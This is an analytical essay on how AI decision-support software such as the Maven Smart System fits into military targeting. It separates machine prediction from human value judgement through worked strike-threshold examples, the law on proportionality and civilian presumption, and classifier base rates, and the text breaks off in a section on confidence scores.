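# Designing human-machine teams for value judgements in military decisions

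## How military decisions are made and where machines enter

Armed forces make decisions by combining estimates of fact with value judgements, which are judgements about what matters and how much. An officer considering an air strike needs to know what is at the location, who is near it and what a given bomb would do there. The officer must also judge how much the target is worth and how much risk to civilians and aircrew is acceptable. Over the past decade, several armed forces, including those of the United States, Israel, Ukraine and China, have adopted or tested AI software that gathers data, identifies possible targets and in some cases suggests how to attack them. Its supporters say that people make better decisions with it, but the quality of decisions is much harder to measure than their speed or number.

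### One strike decision from start to finish

The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a possible target to approving an attack and assessing its result. It varies between services and countries. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the American cycle for planned air strikes, which has six stages and takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the day's flying. In an invented example, enemy rockets are hitting the port through which a force brings in its supplies, and a drone has filmed a long truck under netting in a yard at the edge of a town.

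In the first twelve hours, the commander and senior staff set the air campaign's goals for the coming days. They might decide to keep the port open and to prioritize rocket launchers over fuel depots as targets. This step is almost entirely a matter of choosing priorities, though a bad estimate of the enemy's plans can lead to bad choices.

Target development comes next and takes about a day. Intelligence analysts collect drone video, satellite images and intercepted radio traffic, and assess whether the truck is a launcher, whether it will still be there on the day of the strike and who lives next to the yard. Each of these estimates has a true answer that someone on the spot could check. Staff officers then nominate the truck as a target, and the headquarters ranks it against the other nominations on a single prioritised list. The ranking is a choice, because imagery can't settle how many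 fuel depots a launcher is worth. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that much of this work has been done in spreadsheets and slides, and that the copies at different headquarters become inconsistent. The risks they list from such errors include collateral damage and fire on friendly troops.

Weaponeers, the specialists who match weapons to targets, then work out what it would take to destroy the truck. The calculation is mostly technical, but it starts from an instruction about how much to destroy. For a building, it depends on whether the commander wants to disable it temporarily, disable it permanently, or destroy only what is inside. Other planners find the aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers, and reshuffle them until the plan works.

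A military lawyer also advises the commander on whether the truck is a lawful target, whether the planners have taken the precautions open to them, and whether the attack respects proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The lawyer gives advice but does not make the decision. The force must also follow rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how it may use violence. They might forbid strikes within a set distance of a hospital, or require a higher headquarters to decide when estimated civilian deaths exceed a certain number. These rules are value judgements too, which someone senior made earlier, in general terms, without knowing about this yard.

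An officer with the necessary authority then approves or rejects the strike. By now the officer has an estimate, perhaps a confident one, that the truck is a launcher, and another that five people sleep in the house behind it. The officer has to decide whether stopping the rockets is worth the danger to those five people.

Some of the remaining work is clerical. The staff spend about six hours turning the plan into an air tasking order, which assigns every mission for a 24-hour period. Crews then fly the missions, and a pilot who sees children in the yard may have to decide again whether to strike. Afterwards, analysts use new imagery to estimate what the bomb did, and the commander decides whether that is enough.

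The process takes three or four days from guidance to impact even when it goes well, but a truck can leave in ten minutes. Air forces therefore keep a few aircraft on call for dynamic targeting, which handles targets that turn up outside the plan. The people making the decisions face the same questions but have much less time for each.

In either case, the officer who approves the strike usually works from a summary rather than the raw video. The summary contains a label, an image, a casualty estimate and a short list of options. The person or software that prepares it influences the decision, and most of the new software is used at this stage.

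### Teams, decision support and weapons

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines that share the work of reaching one decision. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey with co-authors from the US Army's research laboratory, defines teaming more broadly, as a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. In the survey's classification, people in such a partnership are heavily involved and collaborate closely with the machine, which has low to medium autonomy. The survey uses the term "human-autonomy teaming" when the machine has high autonomy, and "human-machine interaction" when a person merely operates it through an interface.

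The word "team" is somewhat misleading, because a program that labels trucks cannot care whether the port stays open, as an analyst can. People hold the shared objective, and engineers translate it, more or less well, into something the program can compute.

The machine in such a team is usually a decision-support system: software that gathers data, produces assessments or options and presents them to a person who decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who found no single clean definition in the literature, describe the AI kind by six functions. The software

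- takes in data of many formats and keeps them current in one store;
- generates insights for a particular user;
- lets users build their own displays and reports;
- automates steps that follow a decision, such as writing and sending orders;
- shares the store with other authorised users;
- exchanges data directly with older military systems, so that nobody has to retype them.

The software's output depends on the user's role. A corps artillery officer might get a list of likely threats and the units best placed to hit each one. A theatre commander might get a warning about unusual enemy behaviour, with suggestions for deterring it. Some suggestions amount to a course of action, a planned sequence of steps to reach a commander's aim.

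Decision-support software passes an order to the guns only after a person approves that particular strike. Some weapons instead select and attack targets without further human action. Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that the US military deployed in the 1980s, can work this way. Once operators switch on the automatic mode, the system engages incoming missiles and aircraft by itself, so the operators have made their decision before anyone knows which aircraft will appear. The distinction matters only to the extent that the person approving each strike exercises judgement. If an officer approves whatever comes up on the screen, a system labelled decision support works much like an automatic weapon.

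### How the Maven Smart System works

The US military's main AI decision-support platform is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over soon afterwards and has been the main industrial partner since. "Maven" alone still refers to the wider programme, which also produces image-recognition models. Soldiers and analysts see and use the results on the Smart System.

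Much about the Maven Smart System is secret. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It draws on public demonstrations by the Pentagon and Palantir, unpublished Palantir documents, and journalism, above all Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. These sources are not equally trustworthy, so it helps to track which claims come from which source.

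Manson reports that the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. Unnamed people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. The software puts drone video, satellite images, radar, signals intelligence and documents on one map. Before the platform was introduced, analysts switched between disconnected systems and sometimes carried printouts from one to another.

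Computer-vision models, which are programs trained to recognise objects in images, search the video and satellite feeds and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts are still responsible for checking these labels, and the interface lets them confirm one quickly. CSIS gives no figures for how long analysts spend on a label or how often they reject one.

CSIS bases its account of how a weapon is chosen for a target on the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which show the process running smoothly. A user selects a target that the AI has detected and compares the aircraft or guns in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result through sensor feeds. CSIS also describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks the candidates, but does not give a source for that detail. Time, distance and fuel determine which aircraft can strike soonest.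 According to CSIS, the same interface shows information about civilians in the region, but CSIS does not list expected harm to them among the criteria for comparison.

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came later. The unpublished Palantir documents describe one tool for working through files that users upload, another that provides interactive assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and a third for building new functions without writing code. They also describe a feature that helps staff work out which intelligence they may release to allies. The documents don't show how officers use these tools, so the evidence on that comes from testimony. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action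 and find patterns across thousands of detections. A 2023 Palantir video of an assistant that proposes courses of action showed an illustrative scenario for capabilities the company was still planning.

If Batir's account is right, the machine has moved a long way up the targeting cycle. An adversary's intent is much harder to check than whether a truck is a launcher, and an officer who reads a fluent paragraph about intent may have little to check it against. More recent reporting is consistent with this account. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* summarises anonymous BBC sources, who said that data which analysts reviewed in Maven went on to language models, which helped to identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. If the sources are accurate, a language model now helps to write the summary that a senior officer uses to make a decision.

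The platform has changed since June 2026, mostly by spreading to more users and uses. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at over 100,000 in September, up from about 50,000 in January. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves, whereas an earlier licence had covered only selected units on one secret network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). It is now also used for logistics, positioning forces and simulation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, an item named after the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

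The language models inside Maven have changed too. Until the autumn, it used Anthropic's Claude. On 5 October, after a long dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, available on MyJoyOnline). Six days later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on American television that models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, had already replaced Claude without disrupting operations. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports his claim but notes that he speaks as a contractor. An officer can now use the same screen as in the summer and get advice from a different model that makes different errors.

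### The division of labour that officials claim

The case for these systems rests on a division of labour between people and machines. A UK government concept information note from May 2024, by Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle, describes a scale from decisions made by people alone to decisions made by machines alone. In the middle, people provide the context, goals and constraints, while machines process data, find patterns and make recommendations. The Ministry of Defence released the note unedited to inform a later paper on command and control, so it is material for discussion, not doctrine. American officials describe a similar division. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI tools can reduce work that takes hours or days to seconds.

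The general claim is that machines add precision, speed and scale, and people supply the values. This has some merit. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that before such software people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The numbers are surely rough, and he has an interest in the answer, but they fit the spreadsheets that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. If software gathers the data, people could have far more time for the hard part, but they could also use that time to process more targets, and the division of labour alone does not determine which they will do.

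Walker and Smeddle have their own doubts about machine decisions. They write that these decisions are often hard to explain, and that a machine may not weigh moral considerations as a person would, so a decision that meets the machine's criteria can have consequences that people find unacceptable. Their example is the outcry over civilian deaths in connection with Lavender, the system Israel used to identify Hamas targets. Their account of what people and machines each do well is also dated. It relies on a 2002 comparison in which people are better at inductive reasoning and machines at deductive reasoning, but the AI that now labels trucks in drone video learned to do so by generalising from examples, which is induction. Machines' strengths can change, so a list of current strengths is a poor basis for permanently dividing tasks between people and machines.

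CSIS goes further than the British paper. It concludes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because people can check the AI's labels on the screen. Its explainer includes measures of speed, staff and numbers of targets, but none of judgement. To test the conclusion, researchers would have to give the same proposed strikes to comparable officers with and without the software, and compare how often each group refused the strikes that should be refused. This would require a standard for good value judgements, which a count of targets hit does not provide.

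## What a value judgement is, and how it differs from a prediction

Two officers can agree on every fact about the truck in the yard and still disagree about whether to bomb it. One of them values the port more, or the safety of the five people next door less, and more drone footage won't settle who is right. Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, based their account of military AI on this difference between prediction and value judgement. Their account offers a theory for the division of labour that officials describe and helps show where that division is hard to maintain.

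### The four parts of a decision

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an essay for the Brookings Institution, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Data are records such as video and intercepted radio traffic. Prediction uses those records to fill in missing information. It includes forecasts, but also estimates about the present, such as whether a shape under camouflage netting is a launcher, and machine translations of intercepted messages. Judgement is "the specification of payoffs", or deciding how good or bad each possible result would be. Action carries out the choice, and its effects produce new data.

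The scheme matches the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which officers already know, with prediction in place of "orient" and judgement in place of "decide". The two authors treat it as a simplification, since in a real headquarters all four parts run at once and feed back into one another. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022), a longer journal article, traces the idea to the economist Herbert Simon. Simon wrote in 1959, in a passage that the trade site OODA Loop reprints, that a real decision involves some values, some facts, and some inferences from both.

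*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, illustrates the difference between a prediction and a value judgement with the choice to carry an umbrella. A machine can estimate the chance of rain from past weather, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies the bother of carrying the umbrella. Someone in a good suit and someone on the way to the beach can read the same forecast and choose differently without either being mistaken.

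In an armed force, the most important judgement is setting what economists call the utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a value. Goldfarb and Lindsay equate this function with the mission's objectives and limits, including the rules of engagement. In the strike on the truck, people exercise judgement when they put the port first, rank launchers above fuel depots, write the rule about hospitals, and approve or refuse the attack. The label on the truck and the estimate that five people sleep nearby are predictions, which someone on the spot could check. Nobody can check by observation whether a launcher is worth five lives, though a commander's values can still be inconsistent, unlawful or cruel.

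### Why teams suit some tasks and not others

According to Goldfarb and Lindsay, how useful a machine is for a given task depends on how much good data there is and how hard the judgement is. They set out the combinations in a table, with an example of each.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation is risky (targeting error) |
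| **Difficult judgement** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | People have the advantage (strategy and command) |

Logistics suits machines because peacetime bureaucracy has already structured it, with clear goals and good records. The two authors use a civilian example, described in a 2022 Georgia Tech news release. The mining company Rio Tinto's self-driving trucks run on well-mapped routes and need little human help unless something closes or blocks the road.

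The same machinery becomes dangerous when the goal is clear but the data are poor. A weapon may be instructed to destroy enemy vehicles, but have too little data from the region and weather it operates in to distinguish them from civilian ones. It can then fire on non-combatants or friendly troops. Strategy combines poor data with a hard judgement. Whether to keep fighting for the port or negotiate is a contested question of value, and few past cases are similar enough to learn from.

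Intelligence and planning fall between full automation and purely human decisions. Sensors produce more material than analysts can read, so machine predictions are useful. But nobody can specify in advance what to do about each prediction, so a person has to decide case by case. The machine would contribute little without the data, and the person would mostly add delay if the judgement were easy. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect people to do a lot of work guiding and auditing the software, partly because a change of mission can make the data irrelevant, and it takes a person to recognise when that has happened.

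The table is a little coarse because it sorts whole tasks, and a single strike involves several of its cells. Writing the air tasking order resembles logistics, identifying the truck resembles intelligence work, and the decision about the family next door is difficult even with good data. Tasks can also change columns. If the front shifts to a town that the drones have rarely filmed, plentiful data becomes sparse, and the labels on the screen may look the same as before. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives a general reason to expect such shifts. Commercial AI depends on abundant data, many chances to train and a stable legal order, whereas wars are rare, unpredictable and confusing.

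### A worked example

A small calculation separates the two elements. Suppose the commander can strike the truck or leave it alone. If it is military, the strike brings a benefit B. If it is civilian, the strike does a harm H. The probability that it is military is p, and leaving it alone counts as zero. The expected value of striking is

pB − (1 − p)H

and this is above zero only if

p > H / (B + H).

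The left side of the last line is a prediction, and the right side depends only on values, specifically the ratio of H to B.

Suppose the software and the analysts agree that there is a 0.92 probability, p, that a vehicle is a launcher. One commander thinks the harm of hitting a civilian truck, H, is nine times the benefit of hitting a launcher, B. The threshold for striking is then 9/10, or 0.90, so this commander strikes. Another commander sets H at 19B, which raises the threshold to 19/20, or 0.95, and holds fire. Both have the same evidence, and neither has made an arithmetic error. In units of B, the expected value of the strike is 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.20 for the first commander and 0.92 − 1.52 = −0.60 for the second.

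A better prediction can end this dispute. If another drone pass raises p to 0.97, both commanders strike, and if it lowers p to 0.80, neither does. Their values lead to different choices only when p is between 0.90 and 0.95. Good intelligence therefore reduces the number of hard cases where people disagree about how to act under doubt, but only if the stated probability is accurate, which depends on the classifier's errors.

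The blast also endangers the family next door, whether or not the truck is a launcher. If C stands for that harm, the strike is worth making only when p exceeds (H + C)/(B + H). For the commander who sets H at 9B, a C of just 0.3B raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.93, which rules out the strike. If C is larger than B, the threshold passes 1, and the strike is not worth making even if the truck is certain to be a launcher. A perfect classifier would remove the doubt about the truck, but the commander would still have to weigh B against C.

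Commanders don't normally think in such ratios. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung, want commanders to state the numbers so that machines can use them. They divide a choice into four steps: listing the alternatives, listing what could result from each, estimating how likely each result is, and saying how much each result is worth. They would give machines the first three steps, with occasional human help, and keep the last for people.

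DeWees and colleagues also show how to test the point values a commander assigns to outcomes. Suppose she gives 1,000 points to sinking an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier without loss then scores 1,000, and so does sinking two carriers and losing two jets. If she strongly prefers one of these results, the points misstate her values, and an algorithm that uses them will choose against her wishes. This kind of test catches inconsistency but can't show that her values are good, and they warn that a choice can be rational in this sense without being ethical.

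### What the law adds to the calculation

The law limits how a commander may fill in B and H. The main treaty on the conduct of attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but never ratified the treaty, though it accepts proportionality as binding law.

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The Pentagon long resisted this presumption, but since 2023 it has instructed commanders in its Law of War Manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

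The inequality does not include this presumption. As B grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If the port is important enough that B is nine times H, the threshold is 0.10, and the calculation favours bombing something that is 85 percent likely to be civilian. In law, the port's importance does not make a person of doubtful status a lawful target. Article 57 also obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify what they are attacking, so a commander with an hour of spare drone time has to use it, even if 0.92 is already above the threshold.

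The treaty sets no percentage for the doubt that triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops. Commanders must therefore still make some judgement about certainty, but states have already made part of it collectively, and a commander cannot set that part aside by assigning the target a very high value.

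An attack must also be proportionate, even when the truck certainly is a launcher. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "concrete and direct" limit what may count towards B, so a vague hope of shortening the war does not qualify. "Expected" and "anticipated" refer to what the attacker could foresee at the time. In the Galić case of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available.

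Deciding whether civilian harm is "excessive" means comparing civilian deaths and injuries with a military gain, but the treaty gives no common unit for the two and no rate for converting one into the other. One could write the rule as C > kB, where C is the civilian harm, B is the military gain and k is the most harm allowed per unit of gain. States have never agreed on a value for k, so someone would have to choose one to build a computer model of proportionality. The formula is useful for showing which disagreements are about facts, but an attack that is not excessive by this measure may still be illegal.

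### The argument that AI makes people more important

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude from their scheme that greater reliance on AI makes people more important in war. When a product becomes cheaper, demand rises for its complements, the products people use with it. Cheaper bread, for example, raises the demand for butter. Judgement complements prediction, so as AI makes prediction cheaper, the judgement that people supply should become more valuable.

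In a theoretical paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model someone who chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and who must make an effort to work out what the risky one would be worth in each situation. They find that prediction and judgement are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable, "as long as judgment is not too difficult". An officer who has no idea how to weigh a launcher against five lives gains little from learning that the truck is 97 percent rather than 92 percent likely to be a launcher. The two military essays put war among the hardest settings for judgement, so war is where better prediction is least certain to make judgement more valuable. The 2022 article is more cautious about the results of using AI than about the importance of judgement. According to the extracts on OODA Loop, it describes the overall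 effect of AI on decision-making as "indeterminate", with organisations expected to make more predictions without always performing better.

A rise in the value of judgement also does not increase its supply. When bread gets cheaper, dairies can profit by making more butter, but an army gets no comparable signal when its captains need more practice at hard choices. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that militaries will need better-educated and more technically skilled people, including in junior ranks, and DeWees and colleagues recommend teaching officers decision science. These proposals are sensible, but the need for training is not evidence that armed forces will provide it.

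The claim that judgement comes from people can mean that only people are able to do it, or that only people should have the authority to do it. The piece in The National Interest leans towards the first meaning. It argues that questions about a leader's aims, resolve and tolerance for risk depend on values, and says, "Only humans can provide the answers." Lindsay was less certain a few months later, in the 2022 release from Georgia Tech. He asked when people would automate judgement, or whether some components of it cannot be automated, and left the question open.

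In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Lindsay describes Claude, which was then part of Maven, as helping planners of the air campaign to "decide on targets and priorities". Setting priorities is judgement by the 2020 definition. Lindsay holds that the software supports people who ultimately decide, and that may well be right about who gives the order. But a language model can now produce a ranked list of targets with reasons, so the claim about what AI can do is weaker than it was when the best-known AI systems labelled images and played Go.

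The claim about authority is stronger. Unlike a program, a commander can answer to a court or a parliament for a choice. But this is a claim about how armies ought to work, so it supports the conclusion that human judgement ought to matter more as prediction takes fewer resources, while whether it will matter more depends on what armies do.

### Values inside the prediction

Value judgements shape the software before an officer sees its output, even though the scheme separates facts from values. Someone has to define the label "military vehicle" and choose the examples that the classifier learns from. A pickup that carries food to soldiers in the morning and children to school in the afternoon could be labelled military or not, and the choice affects who is at risk.

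The cutoff for applying a label also reflects values. Rearranging the inequality shows that a threshold t suits someone for whom H/B equals t/(1 − t). A threshold of 0.90 means a ratio of nine to one, and a threshold of 0.50 means one to one. An engineer might have the software write "launcher" whenever its estimate passes 0.50, perhaps because that is the usual default. If the officer sees only the word and takes it as settled, he or she is in effect acting on the engineer's ratio. The commander who wanted a threshold of 0.95 cannot apply it, because the screen doesn't show the estimate.

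The problem grows when software also selects and combines the evidence. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) examines AI agents built on language models that merge data from many sources for intelligence and battle management. It argues that using these agents makes human judgement in selecting and combining evidence "ineffectual and vacuous", even if a person still receives the evidence and makes the final decision. It leaves open whether human oversight of the agents would be enough. The argument is conceptual and does not measure how often an agent's selection changes a decision. Johnson (2022), writing on automation of the OODA loop, expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur for psychological, organisational and geopolitical reasons.

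Goldfarb and Lindsay partly answer this. They hold that every prediction needs a human decision about payoffs, and that the open question for any AI is who makes those judgements and when. In their terms, the engineer who picked the 0.50 cutoff made a judgement early and from a distance. This preserves the distinction between prediction and judgement, since we can still ask which part of any cutoff is an estimate and which part is a value judgement. It does less to preserve the officer's role. If staff at a software company make the important choices two years before the war, the people AI has made more important may have no military responsibility at all.

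The practical remedy is to show the probability along with the label, record who chose the cutoff and why, and let the commander change it. That would at least make it possible again for the two commanders in the example to disagree.

### Judgement given in advance

Rules of engagement settle some value judgements before a case arises. Software can then apply a rule, such as a ban on strikes within 500 metres of a hospital, to ten thousand proposed targets without anyone making the judgement again.

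Goldfarb and Lindsay suggest that if someone can define precisely the conditions for an action, one judgement can cover many situations, which encourages organisations to concentrate decisions at the top. If the situations are too varied, each prediction needs a new judgement, and people at lower levels make more of the decisions. They compare this with medicine. Some diagnoses lead straight to a standard treatment, so an accurate machine diagnosis leaves the doctor little to do. Others, such as diabetes and depression, allow many treatments, and the right one depends on the patient.

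They expect war to resemble the diabetes case more often than the simple diagnosis. DeWees and colleagues are more optimistic that values can be written down. They think a commander can put trade-offs into the utility function beforehand so that systems can act at machine speed, and that this would convey the commander's values to subordinates better than even carefully written rules of engagement. They want each commander to state these trade-offs explicitly, for instance by recording that a mission carries a 12 percent chance of death for its crew and that the target justifies the risk.

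A written trade-off can be inspected, and a tired officer may apply an unwritten one badly. But the numbers in a written trade-off have to suit situations that their author didn't imagine. A commander may have valued the launcher while it was closing the port, but never said what it would be worth after the ships had moved elsewhere. The system will keep using the old value until someone changes it. Judging in advance works best for limits that should always hold, such as the distance from a hospital, and worst for benefits that change during the battle.

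An average across everyone involved doesn't show how much each person's role changes. If one general's settings govern thousands of strikes, that general's judgement matters more than before, while hundreds of officers who used to weigh cases may have much less to decide.

### Advice in numbers

The machine's advice may change the commander's values, whereas the inequality assumes that those values are already set and the machine only supplies a probability. In *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a 2025 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Peter Layton argues that data-based advice leads organisations to favour what they can count.

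His main example compares manoeuvre warfare with positional warfare. In manoeuvre warfare, a force tries to surprise and panic enemy commanders until they lose the will to resist. In positional warfare, it holds favourable ground and destroys the attackers' soldiers and equipment faster than they can replace them. Software can count destroyed tanks, but nobody has a good measure of a general's panic. He therefore argues that a human-machine team will drift towards attrition without deciding that it is better.

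Layton suggests that this may help to explain the turn to positional fighting in Ukraine in 2023, when Ukrainian forces began using Delta, their battlefield-awareness system, much more widely. He calls the idea "conceivable, but unprovable", and Ukrainian troops that year were also attacking deep minefields and prepared Russian defences, which would have slowed an army with no AI. His other example, from Gaza, fits the mechanism more closely. Lavender made ordinary fighters easier to find quickly than senior commanders, and the ordinary fighters came to dominate the lists of people to attack, although they mattered less strategically. But this pattern could have come from a deliberate Israeli choice to attack the rank and file, so it does not show that the software changed anyone's values.

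The underlying worry is older than AI. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from the Marine Corps University, cites the "body count" of the Vietnam War, when US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's department used the number of enemy dead to measure progress. This precedent makes Layton's mechanism plausible, but it also means that AI need not be the cause wherever the mechanism appears. The foreword to Pfaff's *Fighting with Data* (2026), a US Army study, predicts more broadly that AI command systems will change how armies produce knowledge and exercise judgement.

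Goldfarb and Lindsay don't reply directly to this point. The closest they come is a remark in the 2022 article, in the extracts on OODA Loop, that feedback from actions can be used "to reinterpret judgment". That covers a commander who learns from events what a town or a bridge is worth, but not one who comes to care about time to strike, distance and fuel because those are the columns on the screen.

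Researchers could test Layton's claim, at least on a small scale, by asking staff officers to rank a set of outcomes, having them work for a week with software that scores options on a few measured quantities, and then asking them to rank the outcomes again. If the new ranking gave more weight to those quantities and a comparison group's did not, the software's advice would have changed what the officers valued.

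### Judgement as noticing

The account so far treats judgement as attaching values to outcomes that someone has already listed. Virtue ethics, the tradition that descends from Aristotle, begins before the outcomes are listed. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff College, use *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, as their central term. It is the capacity to deliberate well about what to do in particular circumstances. They distinguish it from *technē*, the skill of producing something by fixed rules. A person with practical wisdom perceives which features of a situation matter morally, and no one can fully specify those features in advance.

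Suppose the people in the house have hung a white sheet from an upstairs window. An analyst might see laundry, or a family trying to tell someone above that they are there and want no part in the fighting. If nobody notices the sheet, it is left out of C, and the calculation still produces an answer. DeWees and colleagues would have machines list the alternatives and outcomes and leave it to people to value them. On the Aristotelian view, much of the judgement has been made by then, because whoever draws up the list has decided what there is to care about.

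The two approaches also disagree about where good values come from. Expected-utility reasoning takes a commander's payoffs as given and works out which choice fits them, so a commander who set H at zero could be consistent and still be a bad judge. Ringquist and Thompson hold that people must already be oriented towards the good to deliberate well, and that they acquire this orientation through practice, becoming just by doing just acts. They therefore worry that officers who habitually defer to a machine may lose moral skill, even when its recommendations are accurate. They do not reject the software, and they add that an officer who ignores a tool that would improve decisions may lack prudence.

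An economist can reply, correctly, that any consideration fits into the payoffs once someone has noticed it. This makes the formula a good record of a judgement already made. Practical wisdom, by contrast, is hard to verify from outside. Two experienced commanders may look at the sheet and disagree, and Aristotle provides no threshold to compare them with. An army can at least test its officers' judgement in two ways. It can check an officer's choices against the trade-offs the officer has stated, and it can put a white sheet into the exercise video, leave it off the software's summary, and count how many officers ask about it.

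## What precision adds to a decision, and what it cannot add

The two commanders who disagree about the truck would both welcome a better estimate of whether it is a launcher. Supporters of military AI promise such estimates and call this precision, but people also use the word for bombs that land on their aim points and for attacks that achieve their purpose. An attack can be precise in one of these senses and not in the others.

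### Three meanings of precision

A weapon is precise when it lands where its crew aimed it. A classifier is precise when most of the objects it flags as launchers are launchers. People also call an action precise when it achieves what the commander wanted within the commander's limits, for example on civilian deaths.

The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 hit the car it was aimed at, but the car was the wrong target. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a study for the research organisation CNA, describes how the military mistook a car driven by an aid worker for a suicide bomber's during the evacuation of the city's airport. The strike did nothing to protect the airport and killed ten civilians, including children, whom the rules of engagement exist to protect. A more accurate missile would have hit the same car, but sharper video might have shown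 the crew who was there. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the US Air Force inspector general's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake.

A strike can also fail to achieve its purpose even when the identification is right. The truck may be a launcher and the bomb may hit it, but if the ships have already moved to another port, the commander has put a family in danger for very little benefit.

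The US campaign against alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and Pacific raises the problem of identification again. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*, an inspector general's report says that US Southern Command paused the strikes in late June 2026, partly to evaluate its procedures and partly to help Venezuela after an earthquake. When the strikes resumed in August, the command had new guidance meant to "enhance positive identification" of the boats, but it would not say what had changed. The report suggests that the command saw room to improve how it identified boats, but does not establish that earlier strikes hit the wrong ones.

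### Why a good classifier can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose software examines 10,000 objects in drone footage, of which 100 are launchers and 9,900 are buses, grain trucks and sheds. It finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other objects, which gives 90 correct flags and 495 false ones. The classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 90/(90 + 495), or about 15 percent.

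The same software then examines 10,000 objects, 2,000 of them launchers, in an area where an army has massed its artillery. Its error rates haven't changed, but most of its flags are now correct.

| | 100 launchers in 10,000 | 2,000 launchers in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Other objects flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Classifier precision | 15% | 82% |
| Objects classified correctly | 95% | 94% |

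The last row shows the share of objects classified correctly, which a vendor might advertise as accuracy. It barely differs between the two places, and it can be high even for useless software. Where launchers are rare, a program that never flagged anything would classify 99 percent of the objects correctly.

The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of launchers among all the objects. If b is the base rate, r the share of launchers that the software finds and f the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then

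classifier precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

At a base rate of 1 percent, f affects precision much more than r does. A commander whose threshold for striking is 0.90 could act on a flag alone only if the software wrongly flagged about one other object in a thousand, instead of one in twenty. Raising r from 90 to 100 percent would increase precision only from 15 to 17 percent.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose another sensor with the same error rates examines all 585 flagged objects. It confirms 81 launchers and about 25 other objects, which raises precision to roughly 77 percent, but it misses another nine launchers. Two programs that work from the same blurred video will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second adds much less. An analyst who only glances at the same video has a similar weakness.

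Precision measured on a training range, where most large vehicles are military, therefore says little about precision in a town.

### What a confidence score means

An officer may see a label with a score beside it, such as "launcher, 0.92". Most people would read this as a 92 percent chance that the object is a launcher. That is correct only if the software is calibrated, which means that about 92 percent of the objects it labels "launcher" with a score of 0.92 are launchers, and likewise for every other score.

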